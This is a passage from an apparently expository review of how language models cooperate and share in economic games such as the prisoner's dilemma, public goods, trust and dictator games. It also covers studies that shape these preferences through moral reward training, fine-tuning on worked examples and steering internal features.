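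Models that cooperated at similar rates early in ten-round games could behave very differently in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 per cent of the time in the first round and more than 54 per cent through the ninth, then never in the tenth, as a selfish player should against a partner who uses grim trigger. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the tenth round, when its partner could no longer respond. According to Affonso, people cooperate in the last round only 10 to 20 per cent of the time, though the resilient cooperators in Mao and colleagues' experiment cooperated much more often.

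Affonso suggests that Claude treats cooperation as valuable in itself, but acknowledges that Claude may just not apply backward induction. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses a game that helps to distinguish concern for others from a fixed habit. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. Contributions are not returned. If they total less than the target of 120, everyone loses whatever they have left with probability *p*. A player who contributes an equal share of 20 keeps 20 if the group succeeds. If nobody contributes, each player expects to keep 40 × (1 − *p*), so reaching the target is better for the group only when *p* is above one half.

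Four of five models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-235B) contributed even at zero risk, when a contribution helps nobody. At every positive level of risk, four of the five contributed roughly an equal share, whereas groups of people reach the target mostly when the risk is high.

The original prompt called the fund a "climate account" and hinted at an equal split, but the pattern persisted with neutral wording. Telling the models that only their own final payment mattered reduced most contributions at zero risk. Even with that instruction, only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and an equal share at high risk. When asked separately, several models correctly identified which plan would earn more at a given risk, but they hardly changed their contributions.

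This resembles how people at Lausanne contributed when playing with computers. In both cases, players kept giving when nobody could benefit, so the same behavior in an ordinary game is weak evidence of concern for others. Always giving an equal share can also easily fail in mixed groups. If six players each plan to give 2 in every round, they reach the target of 120 exactly, so one player who gives nothing in the last round leaves them 2 short.

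### Training a model to value fairness

Designers can also train language models with the kinds of rewards they give simulated agents. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Gemma2-2b, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with intrinsic rewards drawn from two moral theories. The deontological reward, based on the act itself, penalized the model for defecting against a player who had just cooperated. For the utilitarian reward, which depended on results, they used the total earned by both players.

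When the partner defects, the utilitarian reward still favors cooperation, because cooperating raises the pair's total payoff, while the deontological rule allows retaliation. The utilitarian model cooperated whatever its partner did. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) notes that moral training can encourage cooperation but make models easier for selfish agents to exploit.

Tennant and colleagues found that some of the learned strategies carried over to four other simple games. *MoralReason* (2025) argues that these games are too similar to the training game to show that the model learned a general principle. The utilitarian model's behavior also changed when Tennant and colleagues swapped the labels of the two actions, so it may have learned partly to choose a particular label.

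The training on two imaginary players described in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* uses worked examples instead of rewards. The researchers calculated each player's best choices in 400 prisoner's dilemmas with the formula

*U* = (1 − κ) × own expected payoff + κ × payoff if the other acted the same way.

κ is 0 for the selfish player and 0.5 for the moral player. Suppose the players move simultaneously, the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the partner cooperates with probability *q*. The moral player's utility is then 1.5 + 1.5*q* from cooperating and 1 + 2*q* from defecting, so cooperating is at least as good as defecting for any *q*. In the training games, the players moved in turn, so the second player's choice could depend on the first player's.

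The researchers trained versions of GPT-4o on these examples, then estimated each version's preferences from its play in prisoner's dilemmas, trust games and ultimatum games. As in Fehr and Schmidt's formula, α measures aversion to being behind and β measures aversion to being ahead. Both were zero in the training examples.

| | α | β | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o before training | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
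| GPT-4o trained to be selfish | −0.03 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4o trained to be moral | −0.01 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

The moral version came fairly close to the intended κ of 0.5. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o had returned cooperation 98 per cent of the time, but the selfish version stopped doing so.

The training carried over to the other games much less than these averages suggest. The selfish version should have kept everything as second player in the trust game, but it returned money 55 per cent of the time. In one ultimatum game, accepting a low offer earned 15 points and refusing earned 10. The selfish version refused every time, although GPT-4o had accepted 54 per cent of the time before training. The moral version invested and returned money in most trust games, but so had GPT-4o before training.

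The researchers also had the models set prices for two competing firms. With a prompt that encouraged competition, the selfish version charged the equilibrium price and the moral version charged less. The lower price was good for customers but doesn't follow from the formula, because a firm that considers what it would earn if its rival charged the same price should favor high prices. The moral model may have drawn on a broader idea of moral conduct than the one in its 400 examples.

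Another method is to change a model's internal activity while it answers. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked the small model Llama-3.1-8B to play the dictator game as either a generous or a selfish person. It gave away 49 per cent of the money as the generous person and 22 per cent as the selfish one. They used a tool that breaks the model's activity into separate features to find those that differed most between the two roles. When they shifted these features in the generous direction, the model gave more, even when the prompt did not ask it to be generous or selfish.

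The same shift made the model more generous in public goods, trust and ultimatum games. In the trust game, it invested 16 per cent of its money without a shift, 43 per cent after a generous shift and 3 per cent after a selfish one. Its answers to arithmetic puzzles hardly changed, so the shift did not just make it give larger numbers. This is evidence that part of its behavior in these games has a common internal source, and that it does not simply recall a separate answer for each game. But a common source does not guarantee that the model plays as people do. Without a shift, Llama gave away 46 per cent as a dictator and invested 16 per cent in the trust game, while people usually give away about 28 per cent and invest about half.
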